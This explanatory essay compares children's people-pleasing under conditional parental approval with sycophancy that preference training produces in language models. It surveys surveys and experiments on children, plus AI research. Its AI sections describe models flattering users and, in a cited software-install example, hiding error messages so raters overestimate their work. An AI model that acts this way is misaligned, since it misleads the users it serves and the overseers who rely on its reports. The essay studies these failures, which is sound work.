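Here b is how much the response benefits the evaluator, and c is the extra pleasure they take in agreement, measured on the same scale. Suppose that pointing out the missing rent benefits the user by 1 more than praising the plan does, and that agreement gives her 1.5 of pleasure. The reward for praise is then 0.5 higher, as in the worked example, and the share of responses that agree rises from 40% to 64%. Her average benefit falls by 0.24, because 24 in every 100 responses have switched from correction to praise.

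If agreement gave her only 0.5 of pleasure, her ratings would still be biased, but the correction would get the higher reward. With the same β of 2, agreement would fall from 40% to about 20%, and she would be better off. In this simple case, optimizing the rating lowers her benefit only when the pleasure of agreement is greater than the benefit lost by agreeing.

Real responses also differ in ways that have nothing to do with agreement, such as clarity. Shapira and colleagues' result for weak optimization applies to any measurable feature of a response, including its benefit. Applied to this rating, it gives:

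change in average benefit ≈ β × (Var(b) + c × Cov(b, A))

Var(b), the variance, measures how much responses differ in benefit. The covariance is negative when agreeing responses tend to be less useful. Benefit falls only if that negative term outweighs the variance. If some responses are much clearer than others and raters reward clarity, preference training can make a model both more useful on average and more sycophantic. A developer who looked only at overall usefulness would see an improvement and might miss the sycophancy.

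For preference training, the second claim is therefore true almost by construction, because the benefit affects the model only through the rating. The size of c for real raters can't be derived mathematically. The 62% in the example is illustrative, and researchers have to measure actual rater bias from people's choices. The value of c may also change, since a user who gave her rating after a month of paying rent might give a different one.

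### Raters who see only part of what happened

Ratings can mislead even when raters care only about the result and not about being agreed with. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what a model did. These raters form a belief about the rest and choose whichever outcome seems better given that belief. Training then favours behaviour that looks good to them.

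In one of their examples, a model installs software and the rater sees only a log. The model can run a command that hides error messages, so if a program doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the model skipped the installation or hid a failed attempt. Suppose a failure with a visible error is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure is worth −6 because she can't fix what she doesn't know about, and skipping the installation is worth 0. A rater who thinks the two explanations are equally likely values such a log at −3. When an installation fails, hiding the error therefore earns a better rating than showing it, although it is worse for the user.

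Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, though the model need not intend to deceive anyone. The model leads raters to overestimate its work more than the best possible behaviour would, and so it scores higher.

The second failure they define is overjustification, in which a model gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The girl would do something similar if, whenever her father came home, she played a piece she had already mastered so that he would hear her practising, and never got round to the difficult one.

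The researchers prove that training on partial observations leads to at least one of these failures whenever the behaviour that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best behaviour it is compared with does not look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. In small simulations, the point where a model switched to hiding errors matched their prediction exactly.

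Lang and colleagues took the name "overjustification" from psychology, where it describes people coming to depend on an outside reward to keep doing an activity. They cite a book that Deci co-wrote. The shared name doesn't show that children and models share a cause, because the two definitions have little in common. The psychological effect concerns a person's motivation, whereas Lang and colleagues' definition concerns only what raters believe and how much value the behaviour produces, so a model could meet it without having any motivation.

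### What it would take to describe a child

Similar covariance formulas appear outside AI. In evolutionary biology, the Price equation gives the part of a trait's change that is due to selection as the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. Replacing reproductive success with e^(βr) gives Shapira and colleagues' theorem. *The Covariance Based Law of Effect* (Borgstede and Luque, 2021) builds on Price's work to describe individual learning and evolution together, and *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends the approach to most learning algorithms. Because covariance formulas apply so widely, it would be unsurprising if some version fitted a child, and the fit would be weak evidence that approval affects children and models in the same special way.

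The formula applies to the girl only if her behaviour varies. She must sometimes say that she is bored, or her father's reaction has no honest answer to make rarer. The formula also can't create behaviour that starts with zero probability. If she had never thought of hiding a teacher's bad report from her father, reweighting would never lead her to it, though she could work it out by thinking about what would upset him.

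Her father's reaction must also be biased, meaning that he responds more warmly to "yes" even when "no" would serve him better. If his affection depended on her being frank, the reward gap would reverse, and the formula predicts she would tell him the truth more often.

Finally, she must learn from his reaction by repeating what earns it. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) doubt that people usually learn from one another this way. They argue that praise and punishment work best when the learner treats them as information about whether an action is good. In their example, a toddler tries to open a box while her mother smiles and encourages her. After the mother leaves, the toddler keeps trying until the box opens. A learner who only wanted smiles should lose interest once they stopped, but the toddler took them to mean she was on the right track.

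In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists tried to use the principles of reward learning they had found in animals to explain how children are socialized. Later studies showed that rewards could increase altruism, but most researchers turned to other explanations, such as observation and instruction.

If the girl treats her father's smile as information, a biased smile misleads her about what is good. She may conclude that she enjoys the piano, or that a good daughter should enjoy it. But she can ask him why he is smiling, and she may learn to discount the smile if she notices that he beams at anything musical. Training a reward model also uses choices as information about value, but the standard method assumes that raters saw everything relevant and chose accordingly.

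The two ways of learning also lead to different predictions if he stops reacting. In the formula, behaviour returns to its starting rate when the reward gap is zero. A girl who kept learning from his reactions would therefore return to saying "yes" as often as she did before his smiles affected her, while a girl who had taken his smiles as information might go on saying it. A language model's "yes" would persist because its internal numbers stay fixed once the developer stops training it.

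Studies of teachers provide part of the evidence that people treat feedback as information. In the two experiments of *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, people trained virtual animals. They seemed to use rewards to comment on each action, more than as something they expected the animal to maximize. The experiments show how people expect a learner to interpret praise, but a child may interpret it differently, particularly if she has reason to think that her father's affection depends on her earning it.

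## Surveys and longitudinal studies of families

If the first claim is right, children whose parents' approval depends on their behaviour should do more to please other people than children whose parents' approval does not. Psychologists have looked for evidence of this mostly with questionnaires. Teenagers or students rate how true statements such as "my mother's affection for me depended on my academic success" are, and answer questions about guilt, self-esteem or mood. The researchers then calculate whether reports of conditional regard correlate with these other answers.

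### How strong the link is

Haines and Schutte (2022), in *Parental conditional regard*, combined 31 samples from 23 publications, with 11,404 participants in all. Their main results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no consistent relationship:

| What participants reported | Samples | People | Correlation with conditional regard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introjection | 5 | 683 | 0.33 (0.26 to 0.39) |
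| Contingent self-esteem | 12 | 3,887 | 0.29 (0.24 to 0.35) |
| Depressive symptoms | 4 | 2,630 | 0.22 (0.17 to 0.26) |
| Relatedness (closeness to parents, friends or partners) | 11 | 2,520 | −0.24 (−0.33 to −0.14) |

Among 200 teenagers, a correlation of 0.29 means that about 59 of the 100 who report the most conditional affection would also be in the upper half of the group for contingent self-esteem, assuming scores follow the usual bell curve. If the two were unrelated, about 50 would be. A large survey can easily detect a difference of that size, but a school counsellor who used reports of conditional affection to guess whether a pupil was in the upper or lower half for contingent self-esteem would be wrong about 41 times in 100.

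The results also vary widely. In one sample of 1,958 adolescents, the correlations with contingent self-esteem were about 0.2. In another sample of 211, they were 0.37 for extra affection and 0.52 for withdrawn affection.

The highest figure in the table, for introjection, has the narrowest evidence base. Avi Assor or Guy Roth co-wrote every study behind it, and they measured introjection with questions that they and their colleagues had written to fit self-determination theory. Assor (2018) notes that this group has produced the most extensive research on conditional regard. A group with another theory might have asked about something else, such as fear of the parent, though that's no reason to distrust the data. Haines and Schutte estimate that allowing for missing studies would lower the figure from 0.33 to 0.29.

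### Feeling compelled and acting on it

The questionnaire items closest to people-pleasing are about parents who showed more affection when the child was helpful and considerate. Under Crocker and Park's theory, this is the kind of condition that should matter.

Assor and colleagues asked 110 university students whether their parents' affection had depended on considerateness, schoolwork, sport and hiding negative emotions. Students who remembered affection that depended on considerateness often felt an inner compulsion to be "overly sensitive to others' needs or feelings". The correlation was 0.53 for mothers' affection and 0.38 for fathers', among the highest in the study.

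The link with the students' behavior was much weaker. The correlations with how often they reported behaving considerately over the past year were only 0.16 and 0.15. For schoolwork, the correlations were close to zero, so students who remembered having to earn affection with good marks had not studied noticeably harder than the rest.

Assor and colleagues also asked students how guilty or ashamed they would feel after letting someone down, for example by refusing an acquaintance's request to meet so they could keep working on their own project. A people-pleaser should find such a refusal hard. Yet guilt and shame over these lapses had almost no correlation with parents' conditional regard for considerateness (0.05 for mothers and 0.01 for fathers). This is one of the few results that bear directly on people-pleasing, but it is only weak evidence against the first claim, because the researchers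 suspected that the measure worked less well for considerateness than for schoolwork or emotions.

Roth (2008), in *Perceived Parental Conditional Regard*, looked at why students help others. Students who recalled more conditional regard from their parents tended to help to feel better about themselves, while those whose parents had supported their autonomy were more inclined to help for the other person's sake. This bears on the second claim because someone who helps to feel worthy may be satisfied with thanks, whether or not the help was useful. However, the students described their own tendencies, and Roth did not check whether the people they helped were better off.

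Haines and Schutte found that introjection was more strongly linked to conditional regard for considerateness (0.40) than to conditional regard for schoolwork, sport or emotional control. The 0.40 is an average based only on these two groups of students, 243 people in all, who were recalling their childhoods.

### Extra affection and withdrawn affection

The girl's father brightens when she says "yes", but there is no sign that he turns cold when she says "no". Roth and colleagues tested whether the difference between these two forms of conditional regard matters. They asked 169 Israeli ninth-graders, aged 14 to 15, about each form separately, and had teachers rate the same students' approach to schoolwork.

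Most of the students reported little conditional regard. On a scale from 1 ("not true at all") to 6 ("very true"), they rated their mothers an average of 2.5 for showing extra appreciation when they worked hard and 1.4 for withdrawing affection when they did badly.

Students who reported extra affection felt more inner compulsion, and those who felt more compulsion tended to suppress anger and fear and to focus narrowly on grades. Students who reported withdrawn affection resented their parents more, and the more resentful students had more trouble controlling their emotions and made less effort at school. In a second study, with 156 students, Roth and colleagues compared extra affection with autonomy support. Autonomy support was associated with a sense of choice and an interest in the material itself.

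These results suggest that withdrawing affection may be a poor way to produce a people-pleaser, since a resentful child may stop trying. Extra affection is more likely to produce one, though what the teachers saw doesn't look much like people-pleasing either. One of the three statements they rated to measure a focus on grades was that the student often argues for better marks without trying to learn from mistakes. A student who does this may be trying to please a parent but is unlikely to please the teacher.

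Haines and Schutte's averages show a similar split. Introjection correlated more strongly with extra affection (0.33) than with withdrawn affection (0.20). Depressive symptoms correlated at 0.40 with withdrawn affection and only 0.07 with extra affection. Contingent self-esteem correlated about equally with both.

Many children experience both extra and withdrawn affection, which makes it hard to tell what extra affection does on its own. *Refining our understanding of parental conditional regard* (Steffgen, 2023) summarizes a study that grouped people by the combination they reported. In it, 3,891 German school pupils, 556 university students and 760 parents of schoolchildren answered questions about how their own parents had responded to their school results. Among the pupils, 58% reported little of either, 27% reported only extra affection and about 15% reported both. Hardly anyone reported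 only withdrawn affection.

The pupils who received only extra affection were doing well in most ways. They were no more depressed or anxious about tests than pupils who reported little conditional regard, and they felt more competent in their parent's company. But their self-esteem depended more on their grades. They also cared more about whether others thought they were smart and about not giving a teacher a wrong answer. This concern is the motive behind impression management, and it's probably the best evidence in these studies that extra affection alone goes with caring about other people's opinion.

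The results for adults were less consistent. University students who remembered only extra affection did not have significantly more contingent self-esteem than students who remembered little of either form. However, parents who remembered only extra affection based their self-esteem on their own child's achievements as much as parents who remembered both forms.

In a second study, Steffgen and her co-workers examined why parents withdraw affection, which psychologists have usually treated as a method parents choose to improve behaviour. They questioned 221 mothers and their children, nearly all aged 12 to 14. Mothers whose self-esteem depended on the child's achievements expected to be angrier about a poor grade. Angrier mothers reported withdrawing more affection, unless they were good at controlling how they expressed anger. Their children, questioned separately, tended to notice the withdrawal,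 although mothers' and children's reports matched only moderately.

Steffgen concludes that some withdrawal of regard is impulsive rather than planned. In such a family, a mother's affection depends on how well she controls her temper as well as on her daughter's grades, so the daughter has good reason to watch her mother's mood, as Crittenden's compliant child does. She may also learn to hide a bad grade, which prevents an outburst but leaves her mother unable to help with the subject. Hiding the grade would improve her mother's reaction at the expense of her mother's interests, as the second claim predicts. The researchers did not ask whether the children hid their grades.

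### Whether the parents are the cause

All these results could hold even if conditional regard had no effect on children. A single hidden factor that correlated 0.54 with both conditional regard and contingent self-esteem would produce the whole correlation of 0.29, because 0.54 × 0.54 is about 0.29. A factor that correlated 0.3 with each would account for only 0.09, though several such factors together might produce the whole correlation.

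One possible explanation for the correlations is the outlook of the person filling in the questionnaire. Haines and Schutte used ratings by children but not by parents. This fits their definition of conditional regard, but it means every correlation in their table links two things reported by the same person. A teenager who thinks badly of herself may also remember her parents as harder to satisfy than they were. Assor and colleagues spread their questionnaires over two sessions, two to three weeks apart, which reduces the effect of a temporary mood but not of a lasting negative outlook.

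The links tend to be weaker but don't disappear when a second person supplies some of the information. In Roth and colleagues' first study, extra affection given for schoolwork correlated at 0.25 to 0.27 with students' own reports of compulsion, and at 0.16 to 0.20 with teachers' ratings of the students' focus on grades.

Assor and colleagues also ran a study across three generations. They asked 124 mothers whether their own parents' affection had depended on school results, and asked the mothers' university-age daughters the same question about the mothers. Mothers who remembered conditional affection had lower self-esteem. Their daughters were also more likely to describe them as conditional, with correlations of 0.21 for the grandmother's conditional regard and 0.36 for the grandfather's. Because mothers and daughters answered separately, one person's negative outlook can't easily explain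 these correlations. But mothers and daughters also share genes and family stories, so the correlations may not be due to parenting alone.

Memory is a related problem, because many participants were young adults looking back on their childhoods, and the parents in Steffgen's first study were 45 on average. Haines and Schutte suggest that memory errors may be negligible in people who have only recently grown up, though they also list recall as a limitation of their results. Someone who has come to see herself as a people-pleaser, perhaps after reading about conditional love, may search her childhood for the cause.

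Children also influence their parents. Haines and Schutte give the example of a child whose signs of depression lead the parents to show conditional regard. A survey would then show a correlation between conditional regard and depression, even though the depression came first.

Research on parenting in general provides evidence for this kind of influence. *Associations of Parenting Styles with Self-Esteem in Children and Adolescents* (Pinquart and Gerke, 2019) combined 116 studies. Children of authoritative parents, who are warm but set firm rules, had somewhat higher self-esteem, with a correlation of 0.26. In studies that followed families over time, children with higher self-esteem had parents who became more authoritative (0.13) and less neglectful (−0.28). Pinquart and Gerke found no evidence that parenting style predicted later changes in children's self-esteem.

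Pinquart and Gerke conclude that the correlations "cannot be interpreted as a pure effect of parenting styles". This doesn't refute the first claim, because they had very few studies that followed families over time, and they examined broad parenting styles and the level of self-esteem, whereas the claim is about conditional approval and what self-esteem depends on. But reading the 0.29 as the effect of parents on children now requires ruling out an effect of children on parents.

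Long-term studies of conditional regard are scarce. Haines and Schutte cite a 2021 paper by Otterpohl and co-workers as evidence that parents and children influence each other. Otterpohl's team questioned one group of 188 adolescents three times and another of 189 twice. In their own analysis, Haines and Schutte averaged the correlations from different occasions, so their overall figure does not show whether conditional regard came before or after the things it was correlated with.

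A 2020 study led by Assor followed mothers from pregnancy and found that their conditional regard predicted how helpless their children later became after failure. A mother's attitude to conditional regard before the birth can't be a response to her child's behavior, so this is better evidence of the direction of influence than any survey of teenagers. However, the finding concerns helplessness after failure rather than people-pleasing. Mothers' attitudes in pregnancy were also only a rough guide to their later behavior, with a correlation of about 0.30 with the conditional regard that researchers observed.

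Measuring parents before the birth doesn't rule out shared genes, such as those behind an anxious temperament, as an explanation. Haines and Schutte point out that depression and the capacity for self-regulation are both partly genetic, and warn that the correlations may overstate the true effect of conditional regard. Studies of adopted children could help, because adoptive parents pass on their habits but not their genes.

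The link may also vary between cultures. Ng, Pomerantz and Lam reported in 2007 that Chinese parents, according to their children, focused more on failure than European American parents did. Affection that is withdrawn but never increased was rare in the German samples, but it might therefore be more common elsewhere. A child who sees the same response in every family she knows might take it less personally. Within the United States, one dissertation in Haines and Schutte's review found that the correlation between conditional regard and contingent self-esteem ranged from 0.12 among Black men to 0.46 among Black women. Each group had only 52 to 89 people, so some of that spread is probably due to chance.

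### The missing measure of pleasing

Even if every correlation in these studies were causal, they would mostly show that conditional approval makes children feel pressured, low or dependent on success, whereas the first claim is about how children behave towards other people. A child whose self-esteem depends on marks may study rather than try to please people, and the resentment Roth and colleagues found among students suggests that conditional approval can even make a child less willing to please.

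None of these studies tests the second claim either, because none compares a response that would please the parent with one that would serve the parent better. If the girl had taken part in Assor and colleagues' study, she could have reported that she feels driven to consider other people's feelings and that her father is more affectionate when she does. Those answers would have counted as evidence for the effects of conditional regard, but no question would have revealed that she finds the piano boring and tells her father she enjoys it.

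## Laboratory experiments with children

Experimenters can ask for a child's opinion in private and again in front of someone the child might want to please. They also choose at random which children are watched or praised, so children with anxious temperaments or gloomy memories should be about equally common in each group. But these experiments change only a few minutes of a child's life, usually with a stranger in the parent's place.

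### Rating a drawing in front of the artist

In a study of flattery published in 2007, Genyue Fu and Kang Lee compared how Chinese preschoolers rated a drawing when the artist was in the room and when the artist was away. According to University of Toronto Magazine's *When Flattery Rears Its Head*, three-year-olds rated the drawing consistently whether or not the artist was there, half of the four-year-olds flattered the artist, and five- and six-year-olds did so too. In a follow-up, six-year-olds raised their ratings more for people they were likely to meet again. This makes sense if flattery helps to maintain a relationship, such as a girl's relationship with her father, whom she is very likely to see again.

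Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé (2012), in *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management*, gave the same task to 36 boys aged 12 to 15, half of them autistic. Each boy rated ten drawings from 1 to 7 for one experimenter, who then left. A second experimenter leafed through the pile and asked him to rate two drawings again. She said nothing special about one, but when she reached the other she exclaimed, "Oh, that's my drawing!"

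The boys without autism raised their rating of the experimenter's drawing by an average of one point and left the other rating unchanged. The autistic boys raised theirs by only 0.1 on average, but some changed their ratings by as much as three points, in both directions, so the result doesn't show that autistic boys don't flatter. Across both groups, boys who took less pleasure in other people's company also flattered less, with a correlation of −0.53. So children may differ in flattery for reasons that have little to do with how their parents gave affection. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the autistic boys cared less about the experimenter's opinion or didn't realize that a low rating might hurt her.

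Toddlers already adjust their behavior to an adult's reactions. The Emory Wheel, a student newspaper, describes an experiment by the psychologist Sara Botto in which a researcher reacted happily to one remote control and unhappily to another. Children used the first remote more when the researcher was watching them and the second more when she wasn't. They had no preference when she had reacted neutrally to both.

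This is hard to reconcile with the idea that children treat a reaction as information about what is good. A toddler who had concluded that the disapproved remote was bad should have avoided it even when nobody was looking. She may just have been curious about it, but her behaviour still depended on whether the adult could see.

### An audience with no power over the child

A child who behaves better in front of an adult may only be trying to avoid punishment or earn a reward. Good and Shaw (2022) raise this objection to experiments on generosity, and Katz, Kushnir and Tomassello (2023) make a similar point about a study by Ma and co-workers. In that study, three- and four-year-olds waited longer in a test of patience if they believed that a teacher or another child would hear how long they had waited. They waited longest when they thought the teacher would hear, perhaps because they expected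 a reward.

In *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) gave 96 five-year-olds a sticker game. In the stealing task, each child was one sticker short and could take the missing one from a sheet meant for a later player. In the helping task, the child had a spare sticker and could keep it or leave it for the next player. Half of the children played alone. The others played in front of an unfamiliar child, about a year older, who sat 1.5 metres away listening to an audiobook.

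Children stole on 4% of trials with an audience and 24% without one. They helped on 28% of trials with an audience and 11% without. Each condition had 24 children with three trials each, so children stole about 3 times with an audience and 17 times without, and helped about 20 times with an audience and 8 times without. The evidence on helping is weak, with a p-value of 0.07 even on a one-tailed test, which covers only a difference in the predicted direction.

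The older child had no authority, so fear of punishment is a less likely explanation, though a five-year-old may still worry that another child will tell. Impression management also need not harm anyone. Here, the next player benefited because a child who wanted to look good left her stickers alone.

Engelmann and his colleagues also tested 14 chimpanzees, who could pull a rope to bring food within another chimpanzee's reach or to move it away. They helped on 34% of trials when a dominant male was watching and on 36% when he was absent. They stole on 20% of trials with him there and on 23% without him. Chimpanzees learn readily from rewards, so that ability alone isn't enough to make an animal behave better before an audience. The comparison with children is loose, however, because the apparatus was different and the same male was the only audience.

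Some children may react to signs of an audience without considering anyone's opinion. *Early Reputation Management* found that three-year-olds shared more after seeing pictures of eyes than pictures of flowers, though pictures can't form opinions of them. To show that a child thinks about how they look to others, a researcher has to change what another person knows about the child.

### Correcting a bad impression

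In *Young children infer and manage what others think about them*, Asaba and Gweon (2022) used toys that they controlled with a hidden remote switch. An adult called Anne watched a child fail twice to make a toy work. The experimenter then explained the trick and the child succeeded. Anne stayed to see the success in one condition and left just before it in the other. While she was away, the child also mastered a second toy that Anne had never seen working. The experimenter then asked which toy the child wanted to show Anne.

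Of 100 children aged three and four, 29% chose the familiar toy if Anne had seen them succeed with it, and 54% chose it if she had seen only their failures. An earlier version of the experiment with 70 children, some of them five years old, gave almost the same figures. Either toy would presumably have earned praise, so a habit of repeating whatever gets praised can't explain the difference. The children seem to have remembered what Anne thought they couldn't do and wanted to show her they could.

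In these experiments with toys, a child who improved Anne's opinion also made it more accurate. Asaba and Gweon separated these two effects in another experiment, with 64 children. An adult looked at a drawing of a tree that she thought the child had made. The child then learned that it was somebody else's drawing, either better or worse than her own. When the adult came back, she let the child choose between drawing and playing with blocks. Drawing would correct the adult's mistake in both conditions, but it would improve her opinion only if she had underrated the child.

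Overall, 42% of the children whom the adult had underrated chose to draw, compared with 25% of those she had overrated, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was much larger among four-year-olds (63% against 19%) and absent among three-year-olds. Some of the younger children had drawn so badly that even the "bad" tree was better than their own. The gap was also clear when the researchers excluded children whose drawings had spoiled the comparison, but they decided on this exclusion after seeing the data.

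If the four-year-olds' result holds up, it gives the second claim some support, because a child who doesn't correct a flattering mistake protects the adult's reaction and leaves her misinformed. But overrating a drawing of a tree does the adult almost no harm, and the children may simply have preferred the blocks unless they had something to prove.

### Reminders of exclusion

Children also try harder to get on with people after a reminder that groups leave people out. Harriet Over and Malinda Carpenter (2009) showed five-year-olds short films in which a group of animated shapes shut out another shape. Although nobody had excluded these children, they then copied an adult's actions more closely than children who had seen other films.

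Later studies give this partial support. De Klerk, Albiston and colleagues (2020), in *Observing third-party ostracism enhances facial mimicry in 30-month-olds*, found a similar effect on how toddlers copy facial expressions. But Stengelin, Toppe and colleagues (2022), in *Priming third-party social exclusion does not elicit children's inclusion of out-group members*, found that films of exclusion did not lead 186 children aged three to seven to include members of another group. Welcoming an outsider is different from copying an adult, so this isn't a failed replication of Over and Carpenter. It does suggest that the films make children seek acceptance more than they make them kind.

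The effect also differs between children. In *Autistic children's language imitation shows reduced sensitivity to ostracism*, Hopkins, Yuill and Branigan (2021) found that autistic children copied a partner's choice of words, but no more than usual after being ostracized. In *Five-year-olds' facial mimicry following social ostracism is modulated by attachment security*, Vacaru, van Schaik and colleagues (2020) had children play a computer ball game in which one peer included them and another left them out. How much the children later copied the peers' facial expressions depended on how securely attached they were. Of these experiments, only this one connects children's responses in the laboratory with their relationships at home, and attachment security is not the same as conditional regard.

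### Praise for being smart and praise for being good

Other experimenters varied what an adult said after a success. Melissa Kamins and Carol Dweck (1999) had 64 young children act out stories in which they completed a task and a teacher praised them as people, praised the result, or praised their effort and method. In the next story, the child made a mistake. Children praised as people then rated themselves lower, felt worse and were less keen to carry on than those praised for their effort or method.

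Kamins and Dweck took this as a sign of contingent self-worth. A child who hears that she is good because she succeeded may conclude that she is bad when she fails. But every child received praise, always after a success, so the experiment varied the subject of the praise and not whether the child had to earn it. The researchers also measured how children coped with a mistake, which is weak evidence of whether they would flatter the teacher.

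In a related 1998 study, Dweck and Claudia Mueller reported that praising schoolchildren for their intelligence made them do worse after a failure. Yue Li and Timothy Bates (2019) tested more than 600 children in China and did not find that such praise reliably harmed performance. Their result concerns test scores in older children, so it doesn't refute Kamins and Dweck's small study, but it is a reason for directly replicating it.

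In *Effects of Ability and Effort Praise on Children's Failure Attribution, Self-Handicapping*, Xing, Gao and colleagues (2018) gave 103 fifth graders praise for ability, praise for effort or no praise, and later had them fail. Children praised for ability were more likely to blame the failure on something other than low ability, contrary to what earlier studies had suggested. They also did more self-handicapping, which means claiming or creating an obstacle that can serve as an excuse. For example, a pupil who says she slept badly before a test is protecting her reputation for being clever without flattering anyone.

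Li Zhao and colleagues (2017) found that young children will also cheat after such praise. They tested 300 three- and five-year-olds with a guessing game. Children the experimenter had called smart were more likely to peek at the answers when left alone than those who had been told only that they had done well or had received no praise. In a 2018 study, the same group told children that they had a reputation for being smart, which also increased cheating.

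A reputation for being good has the opposite effect. *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds* reports that children who were told they had a good reputation cheated less in a guessing game, even though nobody was watching and cheating would have helped them win. In both cases the children seem to have acted to keep the reputation the adult had given them. Whether they cheated more or less depended on which quality she had praised.

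This gives some support to the second claim, because a child who peeks keeps the adult's admiration while hiding what the adult is trying to find out. The result about good reputations limits the claim, because in that case the wish to be admired kept children honest.

### Praise that exaggerates

*Parental praise and children's exploration* defines praise as inflated when it contains a word such as "incredibly" or "amazing". Eddie Brummelman and co-workers (2014) had 240 children aged 8 to 12 copy a painting, then gave each child a note, supposedly from a professional painter, with inflated praise, ordinary praise or no praise. The children then chose more pictures to copy. After inflated praise, children with low self-esteem chose easier pictures, while children with high self-esteem chose harder ones. The researchers also found that adults give more inflated praise to children with low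 self-esteem, so a survey link between the two would partly reflect adults' attempts to help.

A cautious child who chooses an easy picture is trying to avoid disappointing someone. That is related to people-pleasing, but she might avoid a hard picture to spare her own feelings rather than the painter's.

Children don't take exaggerated praise entirely at face value. In *You did incredibly well!*, 79% of children thought a pupil who received inflated praise from a teacher was less smart than one who received modest praise, and 83% thought the first pupil had worked harder. They apparently reasoned that teachers praise a success more lavishly when they didn't expect it. In *Association Between Children's Theory of Mind and Responses to Insincere Praise*, younger Japanese children imagined a teacher praising them after a failure. They were pleased and gave themselves higher marks, but they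 were less willing to try a harder task than after a failure without comment. A simple account of reward would not predict this combination.

### Lies that help the person who hears them

Felix Warneken and Emily Orlins tested whether children flatter to make someone else feel better, and not only for their own benefit. Humintell's *Kids Know It's Sometimes Nicer to Lie* (2015) reports that they tested 80 children aged five to ten, who sorted drawings into good and bad piles. The artist who had made a bad drawing was either sad about it or indifferent. *Children tell white lies to make others feel better* (Warneken and Orlins, 2015) reports that children aged seven and older were more likely to call the bad drawing good if the artist was sad. Five-year-olds showed only a trend in that direction.

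The older children lied more to the sad artist, so they were responding to a need. If they had wanted only to be liked, they could have praised both artists. The lie may have served the sad artist's interests as well as improving her reaction, because an adult who draws for fun may not need an accurate judgment of her work.

Sun, Du and Cui (2026), in *Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict*, studied white lies in Chinese children, first when little depended on the child's verdict and then when the artist could use it. In the first study, 393 children aged 4 to 11 judged a bad painting. When the artist was present and sad, 75% of them called it good, compared with 17% when the artist was absent and indifferent. The odds of a white lie were about eight times as high for an absent but sad artist as for an absent, indifferent one, and 2.7 times as high for a present but indifferent artist.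 Children who lied for the absent, sad artist could not have been trying to get a smile from the artist, who wasn't there, but they may have wanted to seem kind to the experimenter.

In the second study, 236 children aged 6 to 11 judged a painting that its artist was entering in a competition. In some conditions, the artist hoped to win. The experimenter in these conditions explained that criticism might hurt the artist but would leave time to improve the painting, whereas praise would please the artist but might lead to no changes. White lies fell to between 12% and 35% across the four conditions. Children aged 6 and 7 told them more often (31%) than those aged 10 and 11 (14%), the reverse of the age pattern in the first study.

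This resembles the test in which a user tells a model that her savings depend on a business plan. Once the stakes were clear, most children gave the answer that served the artist, which counts against the second claim. But the stakes may not explain all of the fall from 75%, because the second study also used different paintings and had no condition in which a sad artist was not entering a competition. White lies were most common, at 35%, when the artist was present and didn't care about the result. These children also didn't have to work out the artist's interests, because the experimenter had just explained them, whereas the girl's father has never told her how an honest answer would help him.

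### Whether conditional approval creates the habit

None of these researchers picked children with unusually demanding parents, yet most five-year-olds flattered an artist and many preschoolers corrected a stranger's low opinion of them. Conditional approval may therefore strengthen a disposition that children already have. Similarly, some language models are sycophantic before any preference training. But an ordinary sample also includes some children whose parents' approval is conditional, and those parents could be responsible for the effect.

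Rough arithmetic suggests that conditional parents can't explain the whole effect. In the survey of German pupils that Steffgen summarized, 42% reported at least one form of conditional regard. In Sun and colleagues' first study, the share of children who told a white lie was 58 percentage points higher when the artist was sad and in the room than when the artist was indifferent and absent. If 42% of those children also had conditional parents, and all of them lied because of that difference, they would account for only 42 of the 58 points. The other 16 would have to come from the remaining children. The exact figures mean little, because the samples came from different countries and the German pupils were asked about school results. Still, conditional parents would have to be far more common in China to explain the whole effect.

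A weaker form of conditional approval is harder to rule out. Almost every parent smiles at a polite answer and frowns at a rude one, and by the age of five a child has had thousands of such reactions. Three-year-olds have had fewer to learn from, which could explain why they didn't flatter the artist. It could equally be that they can't yet work out what an artist hopes to hear.

Children can also learn flattery by watching others. In a second phase of Warneken and Orlins's study, summarized in Florida Tech's *Sweet White Lie*, an adult first told a white lie in front of the children. Afterwards, even the younger ones were more likely to reassure a sad artist, without being rewarded for it. This is similar to a language model copying flattery from its pretraining text, but the shared cause would be imitation, not the one the first claim proposes.

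### What a single session leaves out

A twenty-minute experiment can show how a child responds to an audience or a compliment, but not how much her years of living with her parents contributed to that response. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether children respond to other people's reactions than about why they do.

Researchers also can't estimate the effect of years of praise by multiplying the effect of one compliment. A child who is praised repeatedly might come to depend on it, or she might learn to discount it, like the children who took a teacher's gushing as a sign of low ability. A stranger's praise is also a poor substitute for a parent's affection, because the child doesn't need the stranger. Experimenters can't ethically make a child believe, even for an afternoon, that her mother's love is at stake.

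Researchers could combine the two kinds of evidence by asking children and parents separately about conditional regard at home, then having the children rate a drawing with and without the artist present. If conditional approval creates the habit, children whose parents' approval is unconditional should rate the drawing about the same either way. If it amplifies a habit that most children have, these children should also give higher ratings when the artist is present, but the increase should be smaller than for children who have to earn affection by being agreeable.

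## Measurements of sycophancy at each stage of training

A developer can save a copy of a language model after each stage of training, so researchers can test the first claim by comparing copies from before and after preference training. They can't make the same comparison for the girl, because they can't question her as she was before her father first smiled at her playing.

### Early disagreement about base models

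Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, trace the dispute to 2022, when Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions a user had stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this agreement. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's larger PaLM base models, and that instruction tuning strengthened it. But OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy when the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of Perez's opinion tests on them that year. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

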